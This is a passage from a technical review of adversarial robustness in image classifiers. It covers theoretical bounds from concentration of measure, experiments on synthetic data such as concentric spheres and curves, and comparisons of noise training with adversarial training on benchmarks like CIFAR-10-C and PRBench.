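a random picture from the class either has the wrong label already or gets one after some change of ℓ2 length at most ε.

The proof starts with the region of the cube that the classifier gives other labels. This region fills at least half the volume, so expanding it by ε covers nearly all of the cube. Only images in the small remainder have no differently labeled point within ε, and the probability that an image falls there is at most the remainder's volume times U.

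For an even spread and ε = 1, the formula gives 99.97% for any input dimension n. In a cube with the same dimension as CIFAR-10, two random points are typically about 23 apart, so a change of length 1 is small.

The guarantee quickly disappears if the pictures do not fill the cube. If each of the 3,072 values is spread evenly over a range just 0.3% narrower than the full one, U is about 10,000 and the formula gives a negative number. For ε = 10, the guarantee holds until the range shrinks to about 81% of the full one, but a change of that length alters a typical value by 0.18, far more than most attacks need. For ℓ∞ budgets such as 8/255, this form of the bound gives no guarantee even if the pictures fill the cube perfectly evenly.

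Photographs fill far less of the cube than these examples, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises the related objection that proofs from concentration of measure rely on most points in a high-dimensional region lying near its edge, so they fail if natural images all sit near the middle.

### Estimates from real images

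Mahloujifar and colleagues measured the concentration of real datasets. They looked for a set that contains a given share of the images but has few other images within ε of it. If such a set exists, a classifier could in principle make all its errors there and be robust on most other images.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, their search has three steps.

1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, so that images in dense areas come first.
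2. Group the densest images into clusters and enclose each cluster in a box with sides parallel to the axes.
3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error set, adjusting how many images to cluster until the set contains the required share.

For ℓ2 perturbations, they built the error set from balls around training images, adding one ball at a time. They then counted how many test images fell inside each set and how many fell within ε of it. The table compares the results with those of robust networks of the time that had similar error rates on clean images.

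| Data and size of change | Images in the error set | Images within reach of it | Images on which attacks beat the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 52.96% |

On CIFAR-10, concentration can therefore account for the vulnerability of at most about 29% of images at that error rate, but attacks succeeded on 53%. Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

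They also suggest that the MNIST network is already close to the best possible under ℓ∞ attacks, but this is harder to establish because their search can miss better error sets. The 8.28% figure is therefore only an upper estimate of the minimum vulnerability that the data impose, which may be much lower.

The contrast is even larger for ℓ2 changes on CIFAR-10. One error set contained 5.14% of the test images, and only 5.83% of the images were within 0.49 of it. In Rossolini's experiment with an ordinary network, PGD found errors within 0.5 of 99.9% of images.

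Gaussian data with a standard deviation of about 8 perpendicular to a flat boundary would produce the same slow growth, from 5.14% to 5.83%. That is 80 times the spread that noise with σ = 0.1 has in any direction. Photographs plausibly vary this much in overall brightness. If they do, a classifier that failed on only the brightest 5% of photographs would be very robust everywhere else.

Real classifiers don't make errors in this ideal pattern, and Mahloujifar and colleagues accept that learning one that does may be infeasible. Two papers from 2021 refine the search. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* uses half-spaces as candidate error sets, a natural choice because they are optimal for Gaussian data. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* restricts the search to sets of images whose labels are sufficiently uncertain,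 which brings the candidates closer to the mistakes that classifiers make. This restriction can only raise the minimum, so more of the vulnerability counts as coming from the data than in the unrestricted search.

### Images packed into a small volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, argue that the impossibility theorems don't apply to data packed into small parts of the input space. Robustness can be easy for such data, which they call concentrated, when the small volumes are well separated. The term is easily confused with concentration of measure, a different property that makes robustness hard because almost all the data lie near any sizeable set.

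They prove that packing is necessary. Scale the data to fit inside a ball of radius 1, and suppose that some classifier has an error rate of at most δ even under worst-case perturbations of length ε. Then at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its images in a volume no larger than

C × exp(−nε),

where C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponential is about 10⁻¹³³. This sounds like extreme packing, but shrinking a ball's radius by 10% reduces its volume even more, by a factor of about 10¹⁴¹. In high dimensions, the condition is fairly mild.

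Packing each class's images into a small volume does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same volume. A robust classifier exists if each class has nearly all its images in its own region and few of them lie within 2ε of another class's region. The classifier can then assign each region, and the points within ε of it, to that region's class.

Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem for a sphere of radius 1, and Pal and colleagues later gave an example on that sphere. Images in the first class lie within 0.1 of a fixed point P, measured along the surface, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class grows without limit near P, so the theorem guarantees nothing for this example.

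A flat boundary at distance 0.1 from P separates the classes perfectly. A perturbation of length 0.01 can change the label of only the 10% of first-class images closest to the boundary and, in high dimensions, almost none of the second class. If the first class were instead spread evenly over the same cap, with n = 3,072, practically all its images would lie within 0.01 of the boundary, so the same classifier would be fragile on that class despite making no errors on clean images.

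Pal and colleagues infer from the robustness of human vision that natural images are probably packed in this way. That is reasonable evidence that a robust classifier exists, but their general theorem gives no method for finding one. Other researchers have proved that finding one is computationally hard for some problems.

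## Experiments on synthetic data with known correct answers

The theorems about nearby errors require a data distribution that someone can write down, and nobody can write one down for photographs. Researchers can instead invent a distribution, train networks on samples from it, and draw millions of test points, enough to measure very low error rates. If they design the task well, they also know a point's true class after a perturbation, so they don't have to assume that it keeps its original label.

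### Two concentric spheres

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues designed a task in which every data point lies on one of two spheres in 500-dimensional space that share a centre. The inner sphere has radius 1 and the outer sphere has radius 1.3. A classifier has to decide which sphere a point is on, which only requires calculating its distance from the centre.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, using each point once. The network made no errors on 10 million random test points from each sphere. With 95% confidence, the error rate on the inner sphere is therefore below about 3 in 10 million.

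Next they searched for errors with a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after every step. This keeps the point on its own sphere, so its true class can't change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors an average of 0.18 away. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The distance of 0.18 does not look as small when compared with the gap between the spheres. A perfect classifier with its boundary midway between them would change its answer only 0.15 outwards from any point on the inner sphere. The errors on the inner sphere itself are unexpected, because they lie close to almost every point even though 10 million random draws found none.

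The same search found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions, although it may have missed some. At n = 100 the average distance was about 0.7.

### The limit for a given error rate

Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about

−Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n

for any classifier with an error rate of up to one half. The proof has three steps.

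1. Among all error sets that cover a share μ of the sphere, a round cap is the one that lies furthest from the average point.
2. In high dimensions, the height of a random point above the equator is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that covers a share μ must therefore start at a height of about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n.
3. The average point is at height 0, so its distance to the cap is about the same as the height at which the cap starts.

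In 500 dimensions, the limit is 2.33/√500, or about 0.10, for an error rate of 1%, and 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million. These values come from the half-space formula with σ = 1/√n, because a random point on the sphere is much like Gaussian noise of that scale around the centre.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks to see how close they come to the limit, using three designs and five training set sizes, from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. They measured each network several times during training, estimating its error rate from a million random points and its average distance to an error with PGD. All the results were close to the limit, though the networks ranged from one with a single hidden layer to one with eight layers and 29 million parameters. At these error rates, rearranging a network's errors could hardly have moved them further from the data.

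This comparison leaves out the most accurate networks because a million samples can't measure their error rates. The network that made no errors in 20 million tests seems to fall below the limit, meaning that its errors are closer to the data than its error rate requires. If its errors formed a cap 0.18 from the average point, the cap would cover about 3 in 100,000 points on the inner sphere, and the 10 million test points there would have included a few hundred errors. The limit is about 0.22 at the highest error rate compatible with the test, and higher at lower rates.

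### How errors can cancel on typical points

The simplest of the three designs, which Gilmer and colleagues call the quadratic network, shows how a classifier can be almost perfect on random points and still have errors near them. Its neurons square their inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + … + αₙzₙ² = 1,

where the zs are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network makes no errors if every coefficient α is between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. If one coefficient is above 1, the network misclassifies inner points that lie along that axis.

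With an unlimited supply of training data, all 500 coefficients ended up in the correct range. With a million training points, the network again made no errors in 20 million tests, but most of its coefficients were wrong. (The paper gives the number of wrong coefficients as 325 in one place and 394 in another, and estimates the error rate as 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻¹¹.) A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so coefficients that are too large offset others that are too small. An attacker can move the point towards the axes with the largest coefficients, so that the small coefficients no longer offset them.

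Gilmer and colleagues also started training from a perfect solution. The average loss went down, but the coefficients drifted out of the correct range, and after 1,000 steps PGD could find errors again. Greater confidence on typical points lowers the loss, and a wrong coefficient has little effect on those points. This experiment suggests why training leaves the few errors that, by the theorem, are enough to put one near most points.

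*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) proves that a classifier can be robust on concentric spheres if it uses the distances between data points. In 500 dimensions, two random inner points are about 1.41 apart, two outer points about 1.84, and one of each about 1.64. These distances can be used to tell which sphere a point is on, and a small step along the sphere barely changes most of them. But calculating the distance between every pair of points takes a lot of computation.

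Some errors on the spheres come from the design of the network. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, studied an earlier finding that trained networks misclassify every training point once it moves straight inwards or outwards to the other sphere. In a ReLU network without biases (constants added to its sums), doubling the input doubles the output. The output has the same sign along any line outwards from the centre, so a point and its projection onto the other sphere get the same label, and one must be wrong. For infinitely wide networks, they proved that a large enough bias at the output solves the problem. They doubt that the original finding has much relevance to realistic data, where direction carries information about the class.

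### Errors on and off the data

On the spheres, the search found errors among possible data points. With photographs, a search could also find errors outside the data, because most arrays of pixel values are not photographs of anything. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) considers a Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate on the data. This classifier has no adversarial examples if the data fill the whole input space, but it can have them if the data leave gaps, because its error rate doesn't depend on how it classifies points in the gaps.

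To tell the two kinds of error apart, Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, generated 60 × 60 greyscale pictures of curves and trained a network to detect whether each curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from 1,200 random numbers and checks for a crossing, so the true label is always known. Slightly changing those numbers gives another realistic picture, but changing individual pixels usually doesn't.

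A ResNet-34 network trained on 66 million pictures, about 55 times as many as in ImageNet's training set, classified 98.75% of new pictures correctly. The difficulty of each picture was measured by searching for the smallest change to its 1,200 numbers that made the curve gain or lose a crossing. Of the pictures the network got wrong, 53% were within the smallest tested distance of such a change, compared with 6% of all pictures. Many of the network's ordinary mistakes were therefore on curves that almost touch or barely cross, which people also find hard.

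A PGD attack on the pixels, by contrast, reduced the accuracy to 12.86% with changes of ℓ2 length 0.15, which are very hard to see. The attack worked about as well on easy pictures as on difficult ones.

Kindermans and Staats then restricted the attack to the 1,200 numbers, recomputing the true label after each change. They tried nine sizes of change, and the most damaging reduced accuracy only to 94.8%, an error rate of 5.2%, compared with 87.14% under the pixel attack. The errors tended to be close to the true boundary.

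The restricted attack has fewer directions to choose from, but this seems too small a difference to explain why it mostly failed at all nine sizes. Each picture depends only on the positions of 100 points along the curve, or 200 numbers, while the pixel attack can change 3,600 values. Having fewer directions would make errors harder to find even if they were equally common on and off the data. But if the boundary were flat and the available directions were random, the required change would be only √(3,600/200), or about four, times as long.

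Training with Gaussian noise of scale σ = 0.08 on the pixels had a similar effect, raising accuracy under the pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%. This noise typically has a length of 4.8, which is 32 times the attack's length of 0.15. If the decision boundary is flat, a network can misclassify up to about 3% of an image's noisy copies and still have no errors within 0.15 of the image. A network can therefore resist this attack without near-perfect accuracy in noise, but a low error rate in noise doesn't guarantee resistance.

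Kindermans and Staats interpret noise training as extending the data to cover the attacked pictures, which fits their view that most adversarial errors occur outside the data. But the noise could also have helped by making the network less sensitive to pixel changes in general, so this result is weaker evidence for their view than the result of the restricted attack. Even after noise training, PGD caused far more errors than random noise of the same length, and most of its effect still came from the part of the perturbation that moved pictures out of the realistic set.

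The protection was slightly weaker at a higher resolution. With images of 120 × 120 pixels, a change of length 0.30 is the same size per pixel as 0.15 at the lower resolution, and the noise-trained network was 88.52% accurate under that attack. Without noise training, the larger images made the network more accurate on clean images (99.59%) but more vulnerable to the pixel attack.

### Comparison with the best possible classifier

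Even if most errors fall outside the data distribution, a fragile network might still be the best possible. Richardson and Weiss (2020) tested this in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, using synthetic images for which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal classifier.

Researchers fitted a statistical model to each of two classes of real images, such as smiling and unsmiling faces. Each model is a mixture of Gaussian distributions that are spread out along a few directions and very narrow in all the others. They then drew new images from both models, and these images look like slightly blurred versions of the originals. Because they knew both distributions, they could compute the best possible classifier, which chooses the class under which an image is more probable.

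That classifier's robustness depends on how the widths of the two classes compare. Suppose that in some direction both classes have the same mean, but one has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other 1. Judged by that direction alone, the second class becomes more probable only 0.03 from the mean. A tiny step therefore takes an image of the narrow class across the optimal boundary, because it makes the image very unusual for its own class but not for the other.

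If all the Gaussians have the same narrow width, this problem disappears. Richardson and Weiss prove that, as that width shrinks to zero, the optimal classifier tolerates any perturbation shorter than half the smallest distance between the two classes' planes. The input dimension does not appear in this result.

They made 12 pairs of face classes and three pairs of digit classes with equally narrow Gaussians, then trained convolutional networks and support vector machines (SVMs) on them. For the five pairs with detailed results, the table shows the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations that changed a correct label. The RBF SVM has a curved boundary, based on how similar an image is to certain training images.

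| Task | Bayes-optimal | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses or not | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup or not | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digit 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digit 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

On the face images, perturbations shorter than about 1.5 were almost invisible, while those of length 3 clearly changed the image. The convolutional networks were more fragile than the optimal classifier on all 15 tasks, although they labelled 98% to 100% of clean images correctly. Making the networks wider or deeper did not make them more robust, and neither did using up to a million training images.

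The difference is unlikely to be due to attacks overestimating distances, because a better attack would find even smaller distances for the networks, and the optimal classifier's distances agree with the theorem. For male and female faces, the average distance from an image to the nearest plane of the other class was 6.2, and the average successful perturbation was 3.3, slightly more than half of that.

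The results for the RBF SVMs are less certain. The attack failed on 4% to 26% of images, and the averages exclude those failures. The SVMs were also less accurate than the networks on most of the face tasks, with 86% accuracy on one task. The optimal classifier is better evidence that accuracy and robustness are compatible here, since it achieved 100% accuracy on every task.

In another of their tasks, each class consists of noisy copies of a single face, and the input dimension n is 49,152. The optimal boundary is a plane midway between the two faces. Crossing it takes a large, visible change, but a convolutional network trained on the same data was fragile. Like Tanay and Griffin's half-black, half-white pictures, this task has a classifier that is robust despite a large gap between random and worst-case perturbations. To cross the optimal boundary, a random perturbation must be about √n,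 or 222, times as long as the worst-case one.

### From synthetic data to photographs

The sphere experiments support the claim that very few errors are enough to put an error near almost every data point, at least when the data spread evenly in all directions. Those errors disappeared when the quadratic network had enough data, so the experiments don't show that they are unavoidable. The curves and faces are better evidence that ordinary training adds avoidable errors, because noise training removed most of the errors on the curves and the optimal classifier did not have them on the faces.

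On MNIST, unlike on the spheres, a network could in principle become much more robust without becoming more accurate. Gilmer and colleagues found that a few directions account for most of the variation among MNIST digits. They took the direction with the most variation and treated the 1% of images furthest along it as errors. The average distance to this hypothetical error set was 6.59, while a convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3.

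We can't tell from the experiments on synthetic faces how much of the fragility on real photographs is avoidable, because Richardson and Weiss chose the widths of the classes. When they added one broad Gaussian to each class of smiling and unsmiling faces, the optimal classifier's average distance fell from 3.1 to 0.8, about the same as the convolutional network's on the original task. Nobody knows which version real faces resemble more. On real photographs from CIFAR-10, RBF SVMs were again harder to fool than convolutional networks, but their accuracy was 7% lower on average. No optimal classifier was available for comparison, so it is unclear whether that loss was necessary.

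The curves also had unambiguous labels, whereas an ImageNet photograph may show both a dog and a pile of cherries. Kindermans and Staats expect that networks trained on a larger and cleaner version of ImageNet would still have adversarial examples, but that noise training would work somewhat better.

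## Training experiments: does protection against one kind of perturbation extend to the other?

If errors under random noise and errors found by searching for worst-case perturbations have the same cause, training a network against either should reduce both. Kindermans and Staats saw this with their synthetic curves, where training on noise stopped most small attacks on the pixels. With photographs, training against each kind of perturbation also protects against the other, but unevenly, and both kinds of training make networks worse at handling some other image changes.

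### Fifteen kinds of corruption

Ford and colleagues compared ordinary, adversarial and noise training on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies corruptions such as blur, fog and JPEG compression to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. They left Gaussian noise out of the average, so the result for noise training does not include the noise used in training. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five levels.

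| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training, σ up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Both methods raise the overall average, but most of the gain comes from three corruptions that are themselves random noise (shot, speckle and impulse noise). On the other 12, the averages are 80.7% for ordinary training, 81.8% for adversarial training and 79.4% for noise training. Without glass blur, adversarial training also averages lower than ordinary training.

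The results for noise are still good evidence of a link between the two kinds of robustness. Adversarial training used no random noise of this kind, yet it raised accuracy on shot noise by more than 23 percentage points. Noise training also moderately improved robustness to small worst-case perturbations, though less than adversarial training did.

Adversarial training and noise training both did badly on reduced contrast. At the most severe level, accuracy was 85.7% with ordinary training, 55.3% with adversarial training and 19.4% with noise training. Heavier training noise, with σ up to 0.4, lowered average accuracy over all 15 corruptions to 74.7%, below the ordinary network's average.

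Protection against noise can also be narrow. A noise-trained ImageNet network correctly labelled 57% of images with the most severe Gaussian noise. When Ford and colleagues tested it on the benchmark's published files, which store the noisy images as JPEGs, accuracy fell to 10%. The compression artefacts are hard to see and were not designed to cause errors.

### Noise as a check on defences

Some defences make the gradient vanish, so a gradient attack has nothing to follow and fails, but they don't move the errors any further from the original image. Ford and colleagues tested several such defences for ImageNet, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels, and randomly resizing the image, after other researchers had shown that they did not work. None improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise.

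Measuring accuracy on noisy images is therefore a simple way to check a claimed defence, because it doesn't use gradients and so vanishing gradients can't distort the result. Ford and colleagues recommend scepticism towards any defence that improves robustness to small perturbations but not to other changes in the images. But the check isn't conclusive, because a defence can fail it and still block the attacks it was designed for.

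### The exception on MNIST

The adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues resists most attacks of up to 0.3 per pixel, but it does worse than an ordinary network in most of the random tests that Ford and colleagues tried, including those with Gaussian noise.

| Test | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
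| Pepper noise | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Noise limited to 100 main directions of variation in the data | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random small distortions of shape | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The adversarially trained network seems to threshold its input, which removes changes of up to 0.3 from pixels that are almost black or white. Gaussian noise is unbounded, and at σ = 0.3 it pushes about 5% of fully black or white pixels past a threshold of 0.5, or around 37 of the 784. Thresholding then turns each of these into a full switch between black and white. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 never produces such switches, so the later layers are not trained to ignore them. An ordinary network adds up shades of grey across many pixels, so much of the noise cancels.

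Ford and colleagues don't spell out this explanation for the lower accuracy, but the pepper noise result supports it. The adversarially trained network loses the most accuracy on pepper noise, which typically sets scattered pixels to an extreme value. CIFAR-10 photographs contain many intermediate shades, so one threshold can't remove small changes from them in the same way.

### Errors that remain after noise training

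Networks can learn to label noisy training images almost perfectly and still fail on new ones. Ford and colleagues trained and tested CIFAR-10 networks at several noise scales.

| Noise scale σ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

The network saw fresh noise each time it was shown a training image, so it could not have memorised particular noisy copies. It had learned to recognise the training images under this kind of noise, but it did less well on new images. Ford and colleagues point out that adversarial training has a similar problem. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues found that a PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack was 25 percentage points lower on test images than on training images.

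These remaining errors limit the worst-case robustness that noise training can provide. With a flat decision boundary, an image can withstand every perturbation of length 0.5 only if its error rate under noise with σ = 0.15 is below 0.04%. The average error rate on test images at that noise scale was 22.5%.

### Why two groups disagree about noise training

From their CIFAR-10 experiments, Sutton and colleagues concluded that training with even large random perturbations did not significantly reduce susceptibility to attacks, and that it caused a large drop in accuracy. Ford and colleagues, by contrast, found a moderate improvement in robustness.

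One likely reason is that Sutton and colleagues, in their main experiments, counted an image as susceptible if their attack succeeded at any length up to 5. If noise training doubled an image's worst-case distance from 0.4 to 0.8, the image would still count as susceptible. Ford and colleagues would record a clear improvement, because they measured the distance itself and also tested attacks with small fixed budgets. If Sutton and colleagues judged their noise-trained networks the same way as their other networks, they could have missed much of the benefit.

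The size of the attack also helps reconcile other results. Noise training protected against attacks on the synthetic curves, but those attacks had a length of only 0.15. In *PRBench*, a CIFAR-10 network trained on weak uniform noise classified only 0.05% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, with what appears to be the usual limit of 8/255, or about 0.03 per value.

If the boundary is flat and the network spreads its weights over the input values as Sutton and colleagues' networks did, an attack with this budget moves an image a distance of about 1.0 towards the boundary. An image could withstand the attack only if its error rate under noise with σ = 0.1 were below about 10⁻²³. Noise training can therefore push the boundary back far enough to stop attacks of length 0.15 and still give no protection against this one.

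The loss of accuracy depends on the strength of the training noise. In *PRBench*, training on weak uniform noise lowered clean accuracy only from 94.9% to 94.2%. In the tests by Ford and colleagues, the network trained on noise with σ up to 0.4 labelled only 76.5% of images correctly after the mildest change of contrast, against 94.7% for the ordinary network. This loss after training on heavy noise is consistent with what Sutton and colleagues found. The two groups also used different networks, and Sutton and colleagues trained theirs to distinguish only two classes at a time, so differences in the task may explain part of the disagreement.

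### High and low frequencies

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, investigated why the two training methods help with noise but hurt under fog and reduced contrast. Their explanation uses the fact that any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change gradually across the picture, as when one side is lighter than the other, while high-frequency waves change sharply from one pixel to the next.

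Photographs have most of their strength in low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies. A network can therefore reduce the noise's effect by relying less on high frequencies, where the noise is strong compared with the photograph. Fog and contrast changes act mainly on low frequencies, so they do more harm to a network that relies on low frequencies.

Yin and colleagues added waves of different frequencies to CIFAR-10 images, one at a time and always with the same ℓ2 norm. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both made networks much more robust to the higher frequencies and slightly less robust to the lowest. When they added random noise only in a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either the noise-trained or the adversarially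 trained network.

Removing high frequencies from the images before they reached the network improved accuracy under noise and blur but lowered it under fog and reduced contrast, much as the two training methods did.

This account also explains why adversarial training helps with noise. Worst-case perturbations of an ordinary network contain relatively more high frequencies, so training against them makes the network depend less on those frequencies. After adversarial training, the worst-case perturbations shift towards lower frequencies. Franceschi and colleagues' formula for a flat boundary describes the same trade-off. The damage done by noise depends only on its variance in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and training that turns that direction away from high frequencies turns it towards low ones.

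Frequency does not fully explain whether protection transfers. Yin and colleagues created random "fog noise" with the same typical strength as fog at each frequency, and added it to the training images. The resulting network was more robust to low-frequency waves but less accurate on fog itself, with accuracy at the most severe level falling from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog has a structure that independent random waves lack, which may be why training on fog noise did not help.

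Training on a broader mixture of images seems to avoid some of these trade-offs. AutoAugment, which applies a varied set of image transformations, improved robustness to nearly all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Yin and colleagues reported that this was the best result on that benchmark at the time.

### Useful cues that are easy to destroy

Networks may depend on high frequencies because these help them label ordinary photographs. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. Images with only low frequencies looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy on them was still above 30%. Accuracy reached 50% on images with only high frequencies, even though the remaining detail was almost invisible to people.

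A cue that predicts the label but disappears after a small change is often called a non-robust feature. Ordinary training does not discourage networks from using such cues, because they improve accuracy on clean images. Earlier experiments found that imperceptibly perturbed images contained features that helped networks to generalise, and Yin and colleagues suspect that the high-frequency cues are related to these features.

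This explanation is compatible with the half-space model, which does not address why training puts the boundary where it is. If the boundary is there because the network relies on fragile cues, protection should extend from one perturbation to another only when both disrupt the same cues. Noise and small worst-case perturbations both disrupt high-frequency cues, but reduced contrast mostly affects other cues.

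### Ignoring a small share of perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose an objective between the average loss that noise training minimises and the largest loss that adversarial training minimises. They choose a noise distribution and a tolerance ρ, and count an image x as a failure only if its noise error rate μ(x) is above ρ. Training then aims to minimise

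P[μ(x) > ρ],

where the probability is over images. With ρ = 1%, for example, the network may get up to 1% of an image's noisy copies wrong at no cost.

To apply this to a general loss L, they replace the largest loss with the smallest number u for which

P[L(x + δ, y) > u] ≤ ρ,

where δ is a random change from the chosen distribution. At ρ = 0, this is the largest loss, except that it ignores any set of changes with zero probability. At ρ = ½, it is the median loss. Robey and colleagues treat this as the average case when the noise is symmetric, although symmetric noise does not guarantee that the median and average losses are equal.

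They justify this objective by arguing that a few rare perturbations cause most of the drawbacks of worst-case training. They prove that, in a high-dimensional setting, a classifier can meet the probabilistic requirement and still be as accurate as the Bayes-optimal classifier, whereas worst-case robustness reduces accuracy.

In high dimensions, though, resisting most perturbations is a much weaker requirement than resisting all of them. For example, with uniform noise of up to 8/255 per value and a flat boundary, a CIFAR-10 image needs to be only 0.04 from the boundary to resist 99% of perturbations. Reducing ρ from 1% to one in a billion raises that distance to only 0.11. To resist every perturbation within the same limit, the image would have to be about 1.0 away if the network's weights were spread as in the networks of Sutton and colleagues. Any value of ρ that can be checked by sampling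 therefore sets a requirement close to the average case.

### Which training gives the best results in noise?

In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods using 229 networks and seven datasets. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. CVaR is a version of Robey and colleagues' method that trains on the highest losses among several random changes. AT-PR is a newer hybrid that uses PGD to find errors and trains on the error surrounded by the largest region of other errors. AutoAttack is a standard combination of attacks.

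The next two columns give probabilistic robustness under uniform noise, which Zhang and colleagues measure only on images the network labels correctly without noise. Multiplying these figures by clean accuracy gives the last two columns, the approximate share of all images labelled correctly in noise. (This leaves out any images that noise happens to correct.)

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct answers kept, noise 0.03 | Correct answers kept, noise 0.12 | All images, noise 0.03 | All images, noise 0.12 |
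|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 88.7% | 61.4% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

By the benchmark's own measure, adversarial training beats noise training and CVaR, and AT-PR is narrowly the best. Zhang and colleagues say probabilistic robustness generally comes "for free" with adversarial training, and they suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve it. AT-PR took 160 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 30 for PGD training and 3 for noise training.

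The ranking changes if errors on clean images count. Under weak noise, the noise-trained network labels about 93% of all images correctly, and the PGD-trained one only about 84%. The PGD-trained network is ahead only under noise much stronger than the noise-trained one seems to have trained on. Ford and colleagues trained networks with stronger noise, and these did better than adversarially trained networks on every CIFAR-10-C noise corruption they reported. Adversarial training is therefore not the best preparation for noise in general, especially if the strength of the noise is known in advance.

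The same choice affects the evaluation of CVaR. Robey and colleagues reported that their method beat all the alternatives by six percentage points on CIFAR-10 when they required robustness to 99% of perturbations. According to Zhang and colleagues, the code for that evaluation appears to include images that the network gets wrong without noise. Zhang and colleagues' corrected scores at the 99% level are 92.6% for CVaR and 98.0% for PGD training. As shares of all images, these scores become about 83% and 82%, and noise training reaches 89%.

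### More tolerance of noise, less of attacks

The two kinds of robustness can also move in opposite directions. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) generate training examples by alternating random noise with gradient steps that raise the loss and keep the image near the original. They give slightly less weight to the examples with the highest loss.

With a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, their method kept 80.6% of correct answers at their largest noise setting, compared with 77.0% for PGD training. Clean accuracy was almost the same, but accuracy under a PGD attack was 32.5% with their method and 45.8% with PGD training. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, their method kept 67.1% of correct answers, compared with 59.0% for PGD training, but its accuracy under attack was 17.3% rather than 24.0%.

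Giving extreme examples less weight may not be the main reason for the gain. Without this weighting, the CIFAR-10 network still kept 79.8% of its correct answers, so most of the improvement came from the way the method generates examples. The weight is proportional to exp(−βL), where L is the loss and the suggested β is 0.001, so an example whose loss is higher by 10 gets only about 1% less weight. It is hard to see how such a small difference could have a large effect.

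They also tested adversarial training with a one-step attack. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, this raised the share of correct answers that stayed correct under moderate noise from 49.8% to 88.9%, but accuracy under a PGD attack was only 0.01%. A network can therefore pass the noise check that Ford and colleagues recommend and still have almost no worst-case robustness at the tested perturbation size.

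### Accuracy under strong attacks

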